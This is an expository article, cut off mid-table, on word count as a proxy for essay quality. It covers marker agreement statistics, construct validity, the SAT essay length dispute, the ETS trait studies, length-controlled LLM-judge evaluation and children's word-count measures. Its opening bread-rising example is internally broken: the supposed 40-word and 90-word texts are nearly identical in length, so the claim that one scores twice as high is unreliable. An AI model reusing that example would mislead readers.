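# Text length as a proxy for writing quality: what it measures and where it misleads

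## Why length is used to stand for quality

Examiners, teachers and software developers often use text length, usually counted in words, as a proxy for writing quality, which is harder to measure. In writing tests, longer essays tend to get higher marks. Some schools track young children's progress by how much they can write in a few minutes. When developers compare computer-generated texts, the longer one is often judged better. Length therefore frequently predicts a quality score, but this doesn't show that length causes the score or that a longer text serves its reader better.

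Two explanations of why bread rises show what a count registers. The short one has 40 words:

Bread rises because yeast feeds on sugar in the dough and gives off carbon dioxide. Kneading stretches the flour's gluten into an elastic mesh, which traps the gas as bubbles. Baking sets the mesh, so the bubbles stay in place.

The long one has 90:

Bread rises because yeast feeds on sugar in the dough and gives off carbon dioxide. Kneading has stretched the gluten in the flour into an elastic mesh, which traps the gas in bubbles. Baking sets the mesh, so the bubbles stay put.

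Both texts contain the same steps, yet the long one scores more than twice as high by word count. Replacing "yeast" with "salt" in the short text would make its explanation false but leave the count at 40. Length does limit how much a text can hold, though it doesn't show how much of that room the writer used. Nobody could fit the gas, the mesh and the oven into ten words, and a writer with 50 words to spare could have explained why dough rises faster in a warm kitchen.

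Length has practical attractions as a measure of quality. *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2* (Attali and Burstein, 2006), which describes an essay-marking program, called the cost and effort of scoring the greatest obstacle to using written answers in large-scale tests. A length count costs almost nothing and gives the same result every time. Human marks are less stable. Education Week (1995) reported that two judges' marks typically correlate at only about 0.50 or 0.60, where 1 would be perfect. The author's identity and handwriting do not affect the count either, but it is not necessarily neutral between groups. *Is a Long Essay Always a Good Essay?* (Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues, 2020), a study of English essays by 2,722 upper secondary students in Germany and Switzerland, found that girls wrote slightly longer texts than boys.

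### Words, characters and tokens

An exact count of length requires a defined unit. A word is usually a run of letters between spaces, but whoever is counting must still decide whether "flour's" and "well-known" are each one word or two. Counting characters avoids that decision and suits Chinese and Japanese, which do not put spaces between words. However, a higher character count can mean more words or longer words.

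Tokens are the pieces of text that a language model processes. A common word is often one token, a rare word may be several, and punctuation marks usually have their own tokens. The same text can have different token counts in different models. Researchers in language processing also use "token" in an older sense, for a word or a punctuation mark, and the two senses are easy to confuse. *Beyond Holistic Scores* (Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, 2026) gives the average length of one set of American school essays as about 365 tokens. *Automated Text Scoring in the Age of Generative AI for the GPU-poor* (2024) gives 366 words for the same set, so the two figures are probably the same kind of count under different names.

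Most research on essays measures length in words. Fleckenstein and colleagues chose word count for comparability, since nine of the ten studies Powers reviewed in *Wordiness* (2005) had used it.

### Trins and proxes

In 1966 Ellis Page, who worked on the computer grading of essays at the University of Connecticut, drew the distinction between "trins" and "proxes" that underlies most later work on the subject. *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays*, his 1967 paper, explains these two terms, which he invented. A trin is a variable of intrinsic interest to the human judge, such as the aptness of word choice. A prox is any variable that a computer measures as an approximation or correlate of a trin. A prox for word choice might be the proportion of words that do not appear on a list of common ones. Education Week (1995) gave the length of the essay as its example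 of a prox.

Page's method did not require a theory of good writing. At least four teachers judged each of 272 high school essays, and typists punched the essays onto cards. A program then counted 30 proxes, from commas to spelling errors, and a statistical procedure found the weights that best reproduced the teachers' marks. A prox was useful if it correlated with those marks, whatever the reason. Page said openly that the aim was to simulate human judgment, without much concern for how people had arrived at it.

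### Measuring how well a proxy works

Five invented essays illustrate the usual statistics. The last column gives the marks from a length-only baseline, which scores essays by word count alone.

| Essay | Words | Teacher's mark | Mark from length alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 200 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 300 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 400 | 5 | 4 |
| E | 500 | 4 | 5 |

The correlation, r, runs from −1 to 1 and expresses how closely two measures move together along a straight line. To compute it, we multiply each essay's distance from the average length (300) by its distance from the average mark (3) and add the five products, which gives 800. We then multiply the sum of the squared distances for length (100,000) by the sum for marks (10) and take the square root, which gives 1,000. Dividing 800 by 1,000 gives r = 0.8. Spearman's ρ, which uses ranks instead of raw values, is also 0.8 here.

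Explained variance, R², is the share of the variation in one measure that the other predicts. Guessing the average mark for every essay gives squared errors totalling 10. The best straight line through the data predicts marks of 1.4, 2.2, 3, 3.8 and 4.6, and its squared errors total 3.6. The line removes 64% of the squared error, so R² = 0.64. With a single predictor, R² equals r squared. "Explained" is used here only in this statistical sense and does not imply that one measure causes the other.

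In Page's data, essay length correlated with the teachers' marks at 0.32, accounting for about 10% of the variance in marks. Average word length correlated more strongly, at 0.51. All 30 proxes together had a correlation of 0.71, accounting for about half the variance. Length still received the largest weight of the 30, so it carried information about the marks that the other 29 did not.

Essay-scoring researchers usually report quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), which measures agreement between two sets of marks. Vaughn and Justice (2015), in *On The Direct Maximization of Quadratic Weighted Kappa*, give the standard definition:

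QWK = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼ Oᵢⱼ) / (Σ wᵢⱼ Eᵢⱼ), with wᵢⱼ = (i − j)² / (N − 1)²

Here Oᵢⱼ is the number of essays that got mark i from one rater and mark j from the other. Eᵢⱼ is the number expected if each rater's marks were the same but paired at random, and N is the number of possible marks. The weight w makes a disagreement of two marks count four times as much as a disagreement of one. In the table, four essays differ by one mark, so the observed squared disagreement is 4. Pairing the two columns at random would give 20 on average. The constant (N − 1)² cancels out, so QWK is 1 − 4/20 = 0.8.

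A QWK of 1 means exact agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The length-only baseline reaches 0.8 here even though it gives the teacher's exact mark to only one essay in five. Conversely, *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2021) points out that a program that gives every essay the most common mark can be right 60% of the time and still have a kappa of 0. Unlike correlation, kappa also falls when a scorer is consistently too generous. If the baseline added one mark to every essay, r would stay at 0.8 but QWK would fall to 0.64. Vaughn and Justice mention the objection that QWK treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, which may not be true in essay marking.

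### What agreement leaves out

Criterion validity is how closely a measure agrees with an accepted outside measure of the same thing. If the word counts of September essays correlate at 0.5 with the grades teachers give for the whole year's writing, the count's criterion validity for that purpose is 0.5. The figure depends as much on the criterion as on the count. Page compared five judges, four humans and a computer, on 138 essays. The correlations between pairs of judges ran from 0.44 to 0.61, and he invited readers to guess which judge was the computer. Attali and Burstein noted that disagreement among human markers limits how well any measure can agree with their marks. They found that scoring by length alone agrees with human marks almost as closely as human markers agree with each other, but wrote that such a system is clearly "not valid."

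That verdict rests on the idea of a construct, the quality that testers want to measure. *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, joint guidelines from three American professional bodies (AERA, APA and NCME), treats validity as how well evidence supports an interpretation of scores. High agreement is one kind of such evidence. Messick's 1995 article *Validity of Psychological Assessment* describes two ways in which scores can fail their construct. They can leave out important parts of it, as a word count leaves out truth, order and grammar, or they can contain construct-irrelevant variance, which is systematic differences caused by something other than the construct.

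Suppose examiners want to measure reasoning, and 60% of the variance in their scores comes from reasoning, 25% from typing speed and 15% from chance. The 25% is construct-irrelevant variance. Messick's term covers only reliable differences, so it excludes the 15% from chance. A good reasoner who types slowly faces what he called construct-irrelevant difficulty, while a student who gains marks by padding benefits from construct-irrelevant easiness. Bejar, VanWinkle and colleagues (2013) studied this kind of padding, in the form of stock phrases that would fit almost any essay, in *Length of Textual Response as a Construct-Irrelevant Response Strategy*.

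Messick warned that people will disagree about what is irrelevant to a test. Skill in communicating mathematics might contaminate a test of mathematical knowledge, yet it belongs in a test of a broader "mathematical power". Similarly, fluency in writing should presumably be rewarded in a test of how well people write under time pressure, but perhaps not in a test of how well they reason on paper.

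### Four ways for length and scores to correlate

"Controlling for length" means comparing texts as if they were all equally long. Whether that makes a score fairer depends on why length and the score correlate.

Length and quality may go together because fluent writers write both more and better. If so, adding words to a text would not improve it. *Statistical causal inference methods for observational research in PER* (2023) recommends controlling for variables that influence both the supposed cause and the outcome, so researchers who want to isolate the effect of length should in this case control for fluency. Adjusting the scores for length instead would remove part of the credit that fluent writers earned by writing well, because length partly reflects fluency. A course that made students more fluent would then look less useful than it was.

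Another possibility is mediation. Developing an idea takes words, and a student who supports a bare claim with a reason and an example writes a text that is better because of what the extra words contain. For example, a teacher might show half a class how to support their claims. If the trained students average 300 words and 4 marks, and the others 200 words and 3 marks, the training was worth one mark. But if every additional 100 words of support also brings one more mark within each group, trained and untrained students whose texts are equally long will average the same mark. Anyone who looked only at the figures adjusted for length would wrongly conclude that the training had no effect.

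Length can also bias the judge. A marker with 200 essays to read sees two full pages, expects a good essay and gives it a high mark, though the second page adds nothing. If this were the only link between length and scores, controlling for length would remove the bias and keep the score differences that reflect quality. People who propose length controls usually have this case in mind.

Finally, the correlation can be an artefact of the task. Adding a blank sheet, with 0 words and a mark of 0, to the five essays in the table raises r from 0.80 to 0.89, although the essays themselves haven't changed. Pooling different tasks has a similar effect. *Automated Text Scoring in the Age of Generative AI for the GPU-poor* describes a set of school essays in which one task drew answers averaging 94 words, marked from 0 to 3, and another drew answers averaging 605 words, marked from 10 to 60. Correlating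 raw marks with length across both tasks would mostly measure the difference in scales. Comparing essays within a task and treating blank sheets separately fixes the problem, whereas adjusting for length would only hide it.

### The cost of over-controlling

These causes can operate together, and we cannot tell from the scores alone how much each contributes. *DoWhy* (2021), a paper on software for causal analysis, gives an example in which a treatment has a true effect of 10, but an analyst who mistakes a mediator for a common cause and controls for it gets an estimate of zero. The estimate looks precise, and the analyst cannot detect the mistake from the data. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024), a textbook, calls this over-control bias. *Regression and Causality* (2020) extends the warning to anything a mediator causes, so adjusting for length would also distort the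 estimated effect of the fluency course above.

Controlling for a mediator can be defended when the analyst wants only the part of an effect that does not pass through it. For example, an analyst might control for length to find out whether training improves essays in ways other than making them longer. Even then, the estimate can be biased if an unmeasured factor, such as effort, influences both length and marks.

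AlpacaEval, a test of language models, uses a language model as judge and reports how often the judge prefers one model's answers to those of a reference model. Developers could raise this win rate by making answers longer, so *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced a correction. As *RainbowPO* (2024) describes it, for each model the correction uses a logistic regression (a formula for the probability of a yes-or-no outcome) to predict the judge's choice from the instruction, the model and the difference in length between the two answers. It then sets the length difference to zero to estimate how often the judge would have preferred the model at equal length. The correction raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and a leaderboard of human votes from 0.93 to 0.98, so across the usual range of models it seems to have removed more error than information about quality.

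It did worse on answers that differed on purpose. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) compares win rates, in percent, for three sets of answers from the same model, GPT-4:

| Answers | Human judges | Model judge, uncorrected | Model judge, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.81 | 15.96 | 35.16 |
| Detailed | 61.61 | 65.83 | 54.13 |
| Quality-enhanced | 66.70 | 70.16 | 49.37 |

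In all three rows the correction moved the result away from the human one. People clearly preferred the quality-enhanced answers to the reference answers, but the two are level after length control. Mediation would produce this pattern, since better answers probably needed more words. Two other explanations are possible. Human judges may themselves favour long answers, in which case part of the 17-point gap is bias that the correction rightly removed. The method also needs both long and short answers from each model, and *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that AlpacaEval does not check this condition. If nearly all the quality-enhanced answers were long, the regression had little data for estimating how short ones would have fared.

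### Appropriate heuristic or judgment bias

Researchers who study essay marking interpret the influence of length on markers in two ways. One view, which Fleckenstein and colleagues call the appropriate heuristic assumption, is that longer essays tend to be better, so markers are right to be influenced by length. The judgment bias assumption, as they call the other view, treats this influence as an error because length is partly or wholly irrelevant to writing ability.

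Length can indicate quality partly because a writer needs a certain amount of space to develop a point of view, as researchers have also argued about the SAT essay, formerly part of the American college entrance test. Length may also reflect fluency, which may itself be part of writing quality, most plainly in a foreign language, where a writer struggling for words has less attention left for content and organisation. The most persuasive evidence in the review by Fleckenstein and colleagues comes from primary schools, where text length correlated at 0.62 with marks for content but at only 0.09 with marks for grammar and spelling. If markers were simply impressed by length, one would expect longer texts to get higher grammar marks too.

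The case for bias rests on how well length predicts marks after accounting for other signs of ability. Fleckenstein and colleagues analysed 2,389 essays that students wrote on one topic within 30 minutes. They combined English grades, reading and listening tests and the students' own view of their writing into a single measure of proficiency, which correlated with length at only 0.36. Together with background variables such as gender and cognitive ability, proficiency explained 38% of the variance in the trained raters' marks. Adding length raised this by 24 percentage points to 62%, a large increase for a feature so weakly related to proficiency.

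They do not settle the matter, though, and Fleckenstein and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of proficiency is limited. Raters were instructed to reward well-developed ideas and specific examples, and neither the reading test nor the listening test measured those skills. Students who were good at developing an argument would have written longer essays and deservedly earned higher marks, but in this analysis their advantage would appear as an effect of length.

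Fleckenstein and colleagues concluded that the raters' preference for length was an appropriate heuristic, at least to some degree, but that this depended on the task. When writers have half an hour for an argumentative essay, a long text is a sign of fluency. When they have more time, length may be a poorer sign. In an e-mail, which people expect to be brief, an extra paragraph can come across as rambling.

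## How closely length tracks the marks given to student essays

In timed student essays, word count usually accounts for between a quarter and a half of the variance in marks. Fleckenstein and colleagues note that most studies in Powers's review found correlations between length and marks of 0.50 to 0.70. Recent figures vary more. Rangel and Davalos (2026), in *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, found a rank correlation of 0.73 in a sample from ASAP 2.0, a large set of essays by American students in grades 6 to 10, though it ranged from 0.58 to 0.80 depending on the topic. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) reports 0.71 for ASAP 2.0 but only 0.37 for DREsS, a set of essays by learners of English.

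### The dispute over the SAT essay

The SAT added an essay in March 2005. Students had 25 minutes to argue a position on a general question. Two readers each marked the essay from 1 to 6, and the student's score was the sum.

Les Perelman, who directed the undergraduate writing programme at MIT, soon objected that the readers were rewarding length. Winerip (2005), in *SAT Essay Test Rewards Length and Ignores Errors*, reported his claim that anyone who graded the essays by length, without reading them, would "be right over 90 percent of the time." In the essays Perelman had looked at, about 100 words earned a 1 and about 400 words earned a 6, and the marks in between closely tracked length. When Winerip held up an essay too far away to read, Perelman guessed its mark correctly. He also pointed out that readers spent only two to three minutes on each essay and had instructions not to penalise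 factual errors. Ignoring those errors leaves readers with less to judge, which may give length more influence.

Perelman's evidence was the graded samples that the College Board, which runs the SAT, had made public. There were 15 in a booklet for schools, 23 on a website and 16 used to train readers, so 54 at most. Such samples have to illustrate every mark, including the rare 1s and 6s, whereas ordinary essays cluster in the middle of the scale and many are borderline.

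Kobrin, Deng and Shaw responded for the College Board in *Does Quantity Equal Quality?*, which used 2,820 essays from the first three sittings of the test. The essays covered six topics, and the sample had the same mix of ethnic and language groups as the test-takers. Temporary staff counted the words by hand. When a second person recounted about a tenth of the essays, 77% of the counts agreed to within two words and 94% to within 50.

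Length correlated with the essay score at 0.62 and explained 39% of the variance in scores. The correlation ranged from 0.57 to 0.68 across the six topics. It was 0.59 for Black and Hispanic students and 0.65 for male and Asian students, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant.

The averages make these figures easier to interpret. The mean essay had 290 words, with a standard deviation (a measure of the typical distance from the mean) of 81.5. The mean score was 7.1 out of 12, with a standard deviation of 1.7. The slope of the best straight line is therefore:

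0.62 × 1.7 / 81.5 ≈ 0.013 points per word

Among ordinary test-takers, essays that were 100 words longer scored about 1.3 points higher on average. In Perelman's published samples, an essay marked 6 was 300 words longer than one marked 1. When both readers' marks are added together, that is about 3.3 points per 100 words, more than twice the rate for ordinary test-takers.

Predictions from the line are also imprecise. Their typical error is 1.36 points, compared with 1.7 for giving every essay the average score. Length explains 39% of the variance but reduces the typical error by only about a fifth, because variance is measured in squared units. If the errors follow a bell curve, grading by length alone would come within half a mark of the two readers' average, on the scale from 1 to 6, for about 54% of essays. That is far below 90%, though better than the 44% or so achieved by giving every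 essay the average mark.

Kobrin and colleagues based their case on two short essays, one of 220 words that scored 11 and one of 329 words that scored 12. The line predicts scores of 6.2 and 7.6 for these lengths. The essays show that a student could get a high score without writing much, but they are as untypical as Perelman's samples. A sample of this size should contain roughly one essay as far above the line as the first.

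Some students believed that reaching the second page would impress the readers, and 84% of essays did. Those essays averaged 7.4, against 5.3 for the rest. Much of the gap reflected word count, but after adjusting for that, Kobrin and colleagues still found averages of 7.2 and 6.5. Large handwriting can push an essay onto the second page without improving its argument, so the remaining 0.7 points might mean that readers responded to how long an essay looked. Alternatively, the hand counts may have contained errors, so that reaching the second page gave some extra information about the true length. Either way, the effect was small. Adding the second page to the prediction raised the explained variance only from 39% to just under 41%, and the number of paragraphs added almost nothing.

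Length was a weaker guide to the SAT's full writing score, which combined the essay with 49 multiple-choice questions. The correlation was 0.42, or about 18% of the variance, and even this seems to come from the essay. Length correlated with the essay score at 0.62, and the essay score correlated with the full score at 0.73. If students who wrote more did no better on the multiple-choice questions than others with the same essay score, we would expect length to correlate with the full score at about 0.62 × 0.73, or 0.45, which is close to the actual figure. Word count could stand in for the essay mark to some extent, but it was a poor guide to writing skill as the full test measured it.

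### Length compared with other signs of ability

Fleckenstein and colleagues checked whether marks rise with length only because good writers write more. Their students wrote on a topic from the TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers. English proficiency correlated with length at only 0.36, yet length explained another 24 percentage points of the variance in marks.

The results can be converted into marks on a scale from 0 to 5. When the analysis left proficiency out, 100 extra words went with about 0.52 more marks. Among equally proficient students, the increase was about 0.36 marks, so roughly 70% of the link between length and marks was not explained by proficiency as the study measured it.

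A skill that the study did not measure could account for the rest, but it would have to be strongly correlated with both length and marks. Proficiency and background left 62% of the variance in marks unexplained, and length accounted for 24 of those 62 percentage points. This is equivalent to a correlation of 0.62 between length and marks among students of similar proficiency and background. For a hidden skill to produce all of it, the skill's correlation with length multiplied by its correlation with marks must come to 0.62, as it would if both were about 0.79. It is hard to think of an ability that predicts the length of a half-hour essay that well when the correlation for language proficiency is only 0.36, so bias seems the more likely explanation.

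However, the hidden factor could be developed argument, which the raters were told to reward. An essay's length could plausibly have a correlation of 0.79 with the amount of developed argument in it.

The two raters agreed with a QWK of 0.67, which implies that roughly a fifth of the variance in their averaged marks was noise. Length, proficiency and background explained 62% of the variance, leaving less than a fifth for everything else, including any merit in an argument that did not make the essay longer.

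The same data show that length can mislead as a measure of progress. Students wrote slightly shorter essays at the end of the school year than at the start, so measuring progress by word count would have shown a small decline. At equal length and proficiency, however, the later essays earned slightly higher marks.

### Marks for separate traits

Testing organisations sometimes replace the single holistic mark with analytic marks for traits such as organisation and grammar, so that students can see their strengths and weaknesses. This works only if the marks differ from one another. In *Analytic Scoring of TOEFL® CBT Essays* (2008), Lee, Gentile and Kantor of Educational Testing Service (ETS), the company behind the TOEFL, used 930 essays on two topics to test whether they do. Each essay already had a holistic mark, and trained raters added marks for six traits.

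The table gives the results for both topics, as a range where they differ. "Mechanics" covers matters such as spelling and punctuation.

| Trait | Correlation with length | Correlation with holistic mark | The same, with length removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.35 |
| Organisation | 0.80 | 0.83–0.85 | 0.24–0.35 |
| Vocabulary | 0.82–0.84 | 0.88–0.90 | 0.44–0.50 |
| Sentence variety | 0.79–0.80 | 0.87 | 0.48–0.49 |
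| Grammar and usage | 0.74–0.75 | 0.83–0.85 | 0.47–0.55 |
| Mechanics | 0.60–0.67 | 0.72–0.75 | 0.28–0.40 |

Length correlated at about 0.90 with the holistic mark and at 0.88 with the development mark. The average development mark from two raters had a reliability of about 0.88 and 0.85 on the two topics, meaning that it would correlate at about that level with the average from two other raters. A word count therefore predicted the development marks about as well as a second pair of raters would have.

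The six traits also correlated strongly with each other, at between 0.66 and 0.89. Lee and colleagues attributed much of this to length. They used partial correlation, which estimates how closely two measures would move together if a third did not vary. For measures x and y and a third measure z, the basic formula is:

r(xy·z) = (r(xy) − r(xz) × r(yz)) / √((1 − r(xz)²) × (1 − r(yz)²))

On the first topic, marks for development and organisation correlated with each other at 0.84. Development correlated with length at 0.88, and organisation at 0.80. If length were all the two traits had in common, their correlation would be the product of those two figures, 0.70. Controlling for length leaves a partial correlation of 0.48. Lee and colleagues got 0.39 because they also allowed for a curved relationship between length and marks. Across all pairs of traits, the correlations fell to between 0.15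 and 0.69 after controlling for length. Only sentence variety and grammar, which overlap in content, stayed closely related on both topics.

For 400 of the 465 essays on each topic, one group of raters marked development and organisation and a different group marked the four language traits, including vocabulary. Development and vocabulary still correlated at 0.82 and 0.85 on the two topics. Researchers often attribute high correlations between traits to a halo effect, where a rater's overall impression colours every mark, but that explains these correlations less well because the two marks usually came from different raters. Both groups may have responded in the same way to an essay's length, or recognised the same ability in its writer.

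The study's design inflated the correlations somewhat. Raters had to give essays of fewer than about 90 words the lowest mark on every trait, because such essays offered too little to judge. Essays averaged about 210 words, with a standard deviation of about 104, so this rule may have determined the marks of roughly one essay in eight. Lee and colleagues also chose more than half the essays to represent the whole range of holistic marks. Very good and very bad essays were therefore more common than in an ordinary sitting, and a wider spread of marks raises correlations, as it probably did in Perelman's SAT samples.

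Controlling for length can also remove real differences in quality. When length was controlled for, the link between development and the holistic mark fell from 0.88 to 0.35, while the link for grammar fell less. Lee and colleagues concluded that the language traits have more power to explain holistic marks independently of length. But developing an idea takes words and correcting grammar need not, so controlling for length probably removed more of the real differences in development than in the other traits. The larger drop therefore doesn't show that raters cared less about development.

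Development may be the hidden factor in the study by Fleckenstein and colleagues. The ETS raters' marks for development correlated at 0.88 with both length and the holistic mark, which is more than strong enough to account for the influence of length. But the raters could also see how long the essays were. If length biased them, their development marks cannot serve as evidence that longer essays deserved higher marks. More correlations of this sort will not solve that problem. Kobrin and colleagues suggested writing essays on the same topic with the same examples, differing only in length, and having readers score them. Fleckenstein and colleagues later ran an experiment on length with trainee teachers.

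Studies differ on whether longer texts get higher marks for grammar and spelling. In the ETS study, length correlated with marks for grammar and mechanics at 0.60 to 0.75. *Schreibkompetenzen von Erstklässlern quantitativ-empirisch erfassen* (Pohlmann-Rother, Schoreit and Kürzinger, 2016), a study of German first-graders, reported the near-zero correlation of 0.09 mentioned in the previous section. That result suggested that markers can ignore length when it is irrelevant, but the ETS correlations make this less certain.

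The difference may come from the writers. Adults learning a language tend to become more fluent and more accurate together, whereas a six-year-old who writes more may just misspell more words. The rule about short essays also raised the ETS figures. Still, the first-grade result is weaker evidence against bias than it seems on its own, because it may not hold for older writers.

The two studies also had different results after controlling for length. Pohlmann-Rother and colleagues found that first-graders' content marks still correlated with their holistic marks at 0.64, compared with 0.24 to 0.35 for development and organisation in the ETS study. The raters of the children's texts evidently agreed about something in the content other than its quantity.

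### Time, subject and word limits

Perelman blamed the strength of the correlation on the kind of essay the SAT required. College students have to write quickly in exams, he said in Connecticut Public's *MIT Professor Finds Fault with SAT Essay* (2005), but about material they have studied. He proposed setting aside a whole day for writing and giving students readings in advance. In *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments*, he later compared how much variance length and marks shared under different time limits, using College Board reports, a study by Milo Beckman and data from his own assessments at MIT.

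Two English literature exams in Britain are a useful comparison because the candidates had studied the subject. Cambridge Assessment's *How much do I need to write to get top marks?* (2018) covers 5,000 handwritten scripts from a GCSE, an exam usually taken at 16. *How much do I need to write to get top marks at A level?* (2018) covers 5,010 scripts from the A level, which follows two years later. For both, software estimated the word counts from images of the pages.

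Norton's *Essay-writing* (1990), at the far end, examines untimed essays of up to 1,250 words for a first-year psychology course. Its figure in the table and the three rows marked "pooled" come from Perelman.

| Task | Time allowed | Correlation with length | Shared variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essays on unprepared topics (pooled) | 25 minutes | 0.63–0.77 | 40–60% |
| GCSE literature, one essay | 45 minutes | 0.46 | 21% |
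| Essays (pooled) | 1 hour | about 0.45 | about 20% |
| A level literature, two essays | 2 hours | 0.47 | 22% |
| Essays (pooled) | 72 hours | 0.32 or less | 10% or less |
| Psychology essays | No time limit | 0.13 | 1.7% |

The correlation gets smaller down the table, but the pooled figures come from different students, topics and markers as well as different time limits. Students at MIT, for example, are probably more alike in ability than SAT candidates, and a narrower range of ability would weaken the correlation even if everyone had the same amount of time. To isolate the effect of time, researchers would have to give comparable students the same topic and different time limits.

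The literature exams suggest that subject knowledge also affects how closely length tracks marks. The correlation for the 45-minute GCSE essay is about the same as for the one-hour essays in the pooled data, and both are well below the correlation for the 25-minute essays. Preparation could explain the GCSE essay's lower correlation just as well as the extra 20 minutes could. Length still matters when students have prepared, since a correlation of 0.47 is far higher than the 0.13 for the psychology essays.

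A single correlation also doesn't show the shape of the relationship. On the GCSE paper, nearly all answers under 200 words failed. Marks then rose with length up to about 700 words and levelled off, though some candidates got top marks with fewer than 500 words. At A level, marks levelled off at around 1,300 words per essay. One A level candidate filled an 11-page booklet and four extension booklets and got an E, the lowest passing grade, while others got the top grade with two essays of just over three pages each.

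Cambridge Assessment sensibly explained the lower end of the curve by suggesting that candidates must write enough for the examiner to recognise what they know. The flat part is harder to interpret. Examiners may stop rewarding length once an answer is complete. Candidates who write enormous amounts may also tend to wander off the question, so that weaker content cancels out any advantage from length.

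Unlike time and preparation, word limits reduce the variation in length itself. Perelman observed that most writing tasks outside of tests have an expected range, such as 250 to 300 words, and that longer papers within the range are usually no better than shorter ones. Li and Ng (2026), in *ICLE++*, consider that length no longer distorts the scoring in their collection of 1,006 persuasive essays by university students learning English, because the vast majority of the essays have between 500 and 600 words.

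A word limit can lower the correlation between length and marks even if markers value each extra word as much as before. Suppose the SAT had accepted only essays within a 100-word range, with lengths spread evenly across it, while each word was still worth 0.013 points and all other differences between essays stayed the same. The correlation would drop from 0.62 to about 0.26, and length would explain 7% of the variance instead of 39%. The low figure for the psychology essays may be partly due to their 1,250-word limit, since students probably wrote close to it, so it is weak evidence that the markers were indifferent to length. The limit would still have made the marking fairer to students, because nobody could gain much by writing more.

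Length limits also make it possible to check how much agreement between markers depends on length. Perelman argued that their agreement on short timed essays is largely a function of length. If so, agreement should fall when essays are nearly equally long. In Li and Ng's collection, two annotators scored each essay and reached a QWK of 0.805 for overall quality, higher than the 0.67 for the timed TOEFL essays, which ranged from 41 to 727 words. So readers can agree closely without much help from length, at least under favourable conditions. Li and Ng had picked their six annotators from more than 30 applicants for their consistency, and told them to score ten separate traits before giving an overall mark, which SAT readers had no time to do in their three minutes per essay.

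## Word counts as a measure of children's progress in writing

Curriculum-based measurement (CBM), a way of checking schoolchildren's basic skills, deliberately scores writing by a count, whereas any influence of length on exam marks is a side effect, since markers should judge the writing itself. Mercer and Cannon (2022) describe the usual CBM procedure in *Validity of automated learning progress assessment in English written expression*. A teacher gives the class a story starter, such as "One day on the way to school, I ...", allows one minute for planning and three for writing, and then counts what each child has produced. Some researchers allow up to ten minutes.

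Teachers can use word counts to screen a whole class a few times a year for children who need help. They can also monitor a child's progress by having the child write as often as once a week, plotting the counts against a goal for the year, and changing the teaching if the child falls behind. Published achievement tests usually take place once or twice a year, which is too seldom to show whether a few weeks of extra help worked (Gansle, Gilbertson and VanDerHeyden, 2006, *Elementary School Teachers' Perceptions of Curriculum-Based Measures of Written Expression*).

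Counting words works well in reading, where the number of words a child reads aloud correctly in a minute is a good predictor of comprehension. It is less suited to writing. Every child in a reading test gets the same words, but young writers choose their own and can avoid the difficult ones, as Winkes and Schaller (2022) note in *Generalizability of Written Expression Curriculum-Based-Measurement in the German Language*.

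### Four ways to count

The simplest count is total words written, which includes misspelled words. The number of words spelled correctly excludes them but is counted without regard to context, so "too" counts as correct even if the child meant "to".

The other two counts use pairs of neighbouring words. The third is the number of correct word sequences, which are pairs where both words are spelled correctly and fit the sentence in grammar and meaning, with the right punctuation and capitals. The fourth, correct minus incorrect word sequences, subtracts the number of incorrect pairs from the number of correct ones and can be negative.

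Suppose three children continue the story starter above:

- **Ana:** saw a big dog. It ran to me and licked my hand.
- **Ben:** saw a big dog it run too me and likt my hand
- **Cleo:** saw a cat. It was big. It was big. It was big.

Ben's links, with a plus for each correct one and a minus for each incorrect one, look like this:

saw + a + big + dog − it − run − too − me + and − likt − my + hand

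| Count | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total words written | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Words spelled correctly | 12 | 11 | 12 |
| Correct word sequences | 11 | 5 | 11 |
| Correct minus incorrect sequences | 11 | −1 | 11 |

For simplicity, this example leaves out links between words and punctuation marks, which Aitken and Martinussen (2013) also count in *Exploring predictors of performance on a curriculum-based measure of written expression*.

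Total words do not distinguish the three texts, and correct spelling barely distinguishes Ben's from the others. The sequence counts show a large difference between Ana and Ben, but Cleo still gets full credit for writing the same sentence three times. Even the most elaborate of the four counts measures only accuracy and amount, so a child can score well without having much to say.

### How well the counts predict writing tests

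Early results for total words were promising. Romig and Olsen, in *Technical Features of Slopes for Curriculum-Based Measures of Secondary Writing*, report that Deno, Mirkin and Marston (1980) found correlations of 0.63 to 0.82 with a standard writing test among children in grades 3 to 6. Later studies were less favourable. Gansle, Noell and others, in *Moving Beyond Total Words Written* (2002), found correlations of 0.10 and 0.15. In their data, counts of correct punctuation marks and complete sentences were more closely related to scores on a standard achievement test than total words were.

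In a meta-analysis of 21 studies, Romig, Therrien and Lloyd (2017) found average correlations with outside writing tests of 0.37 for total words, 0.44 for words spelled correctly, 0.51 for correct sequences and 0.60 for correct minus incorrect sequences. Researchers in this field usually want a correlation of at least 0.50, which only the two sequence counts reached. Total words accounted for about 14% of the variance in test scores, and correct minus incorrect sequences for 36%.

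A single three-minute text is a small sample, so part of the problem could be chance. Matta, Mercer and Keller-Margulis (2022) tested this in *Evaluating validity and bias for hand-calculated and automated written expression curriculum-based measurement*, with 609 pupils in grades 2 to 5 at two schools in Texas. The children wrote for three minutes on five occasions in one school year. The researchers compared the counts with the pupils' results on the state writing test in fourth and seventh grade, up to five years later. They also scored the texts with writeAlizer, a free program that estimates writing quality.

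Matta and colleagues report seven correlations for each method, covering different grades and intervals between the samples and the test. The table gives each method's average correlation, along with the agreement between two people scoring the same texts.

| Scoring method | One sample | Three samples | Five samples | Scorer agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total words written | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
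| Words spelled correctly | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.98 |
| Correct word sequences | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.96 |
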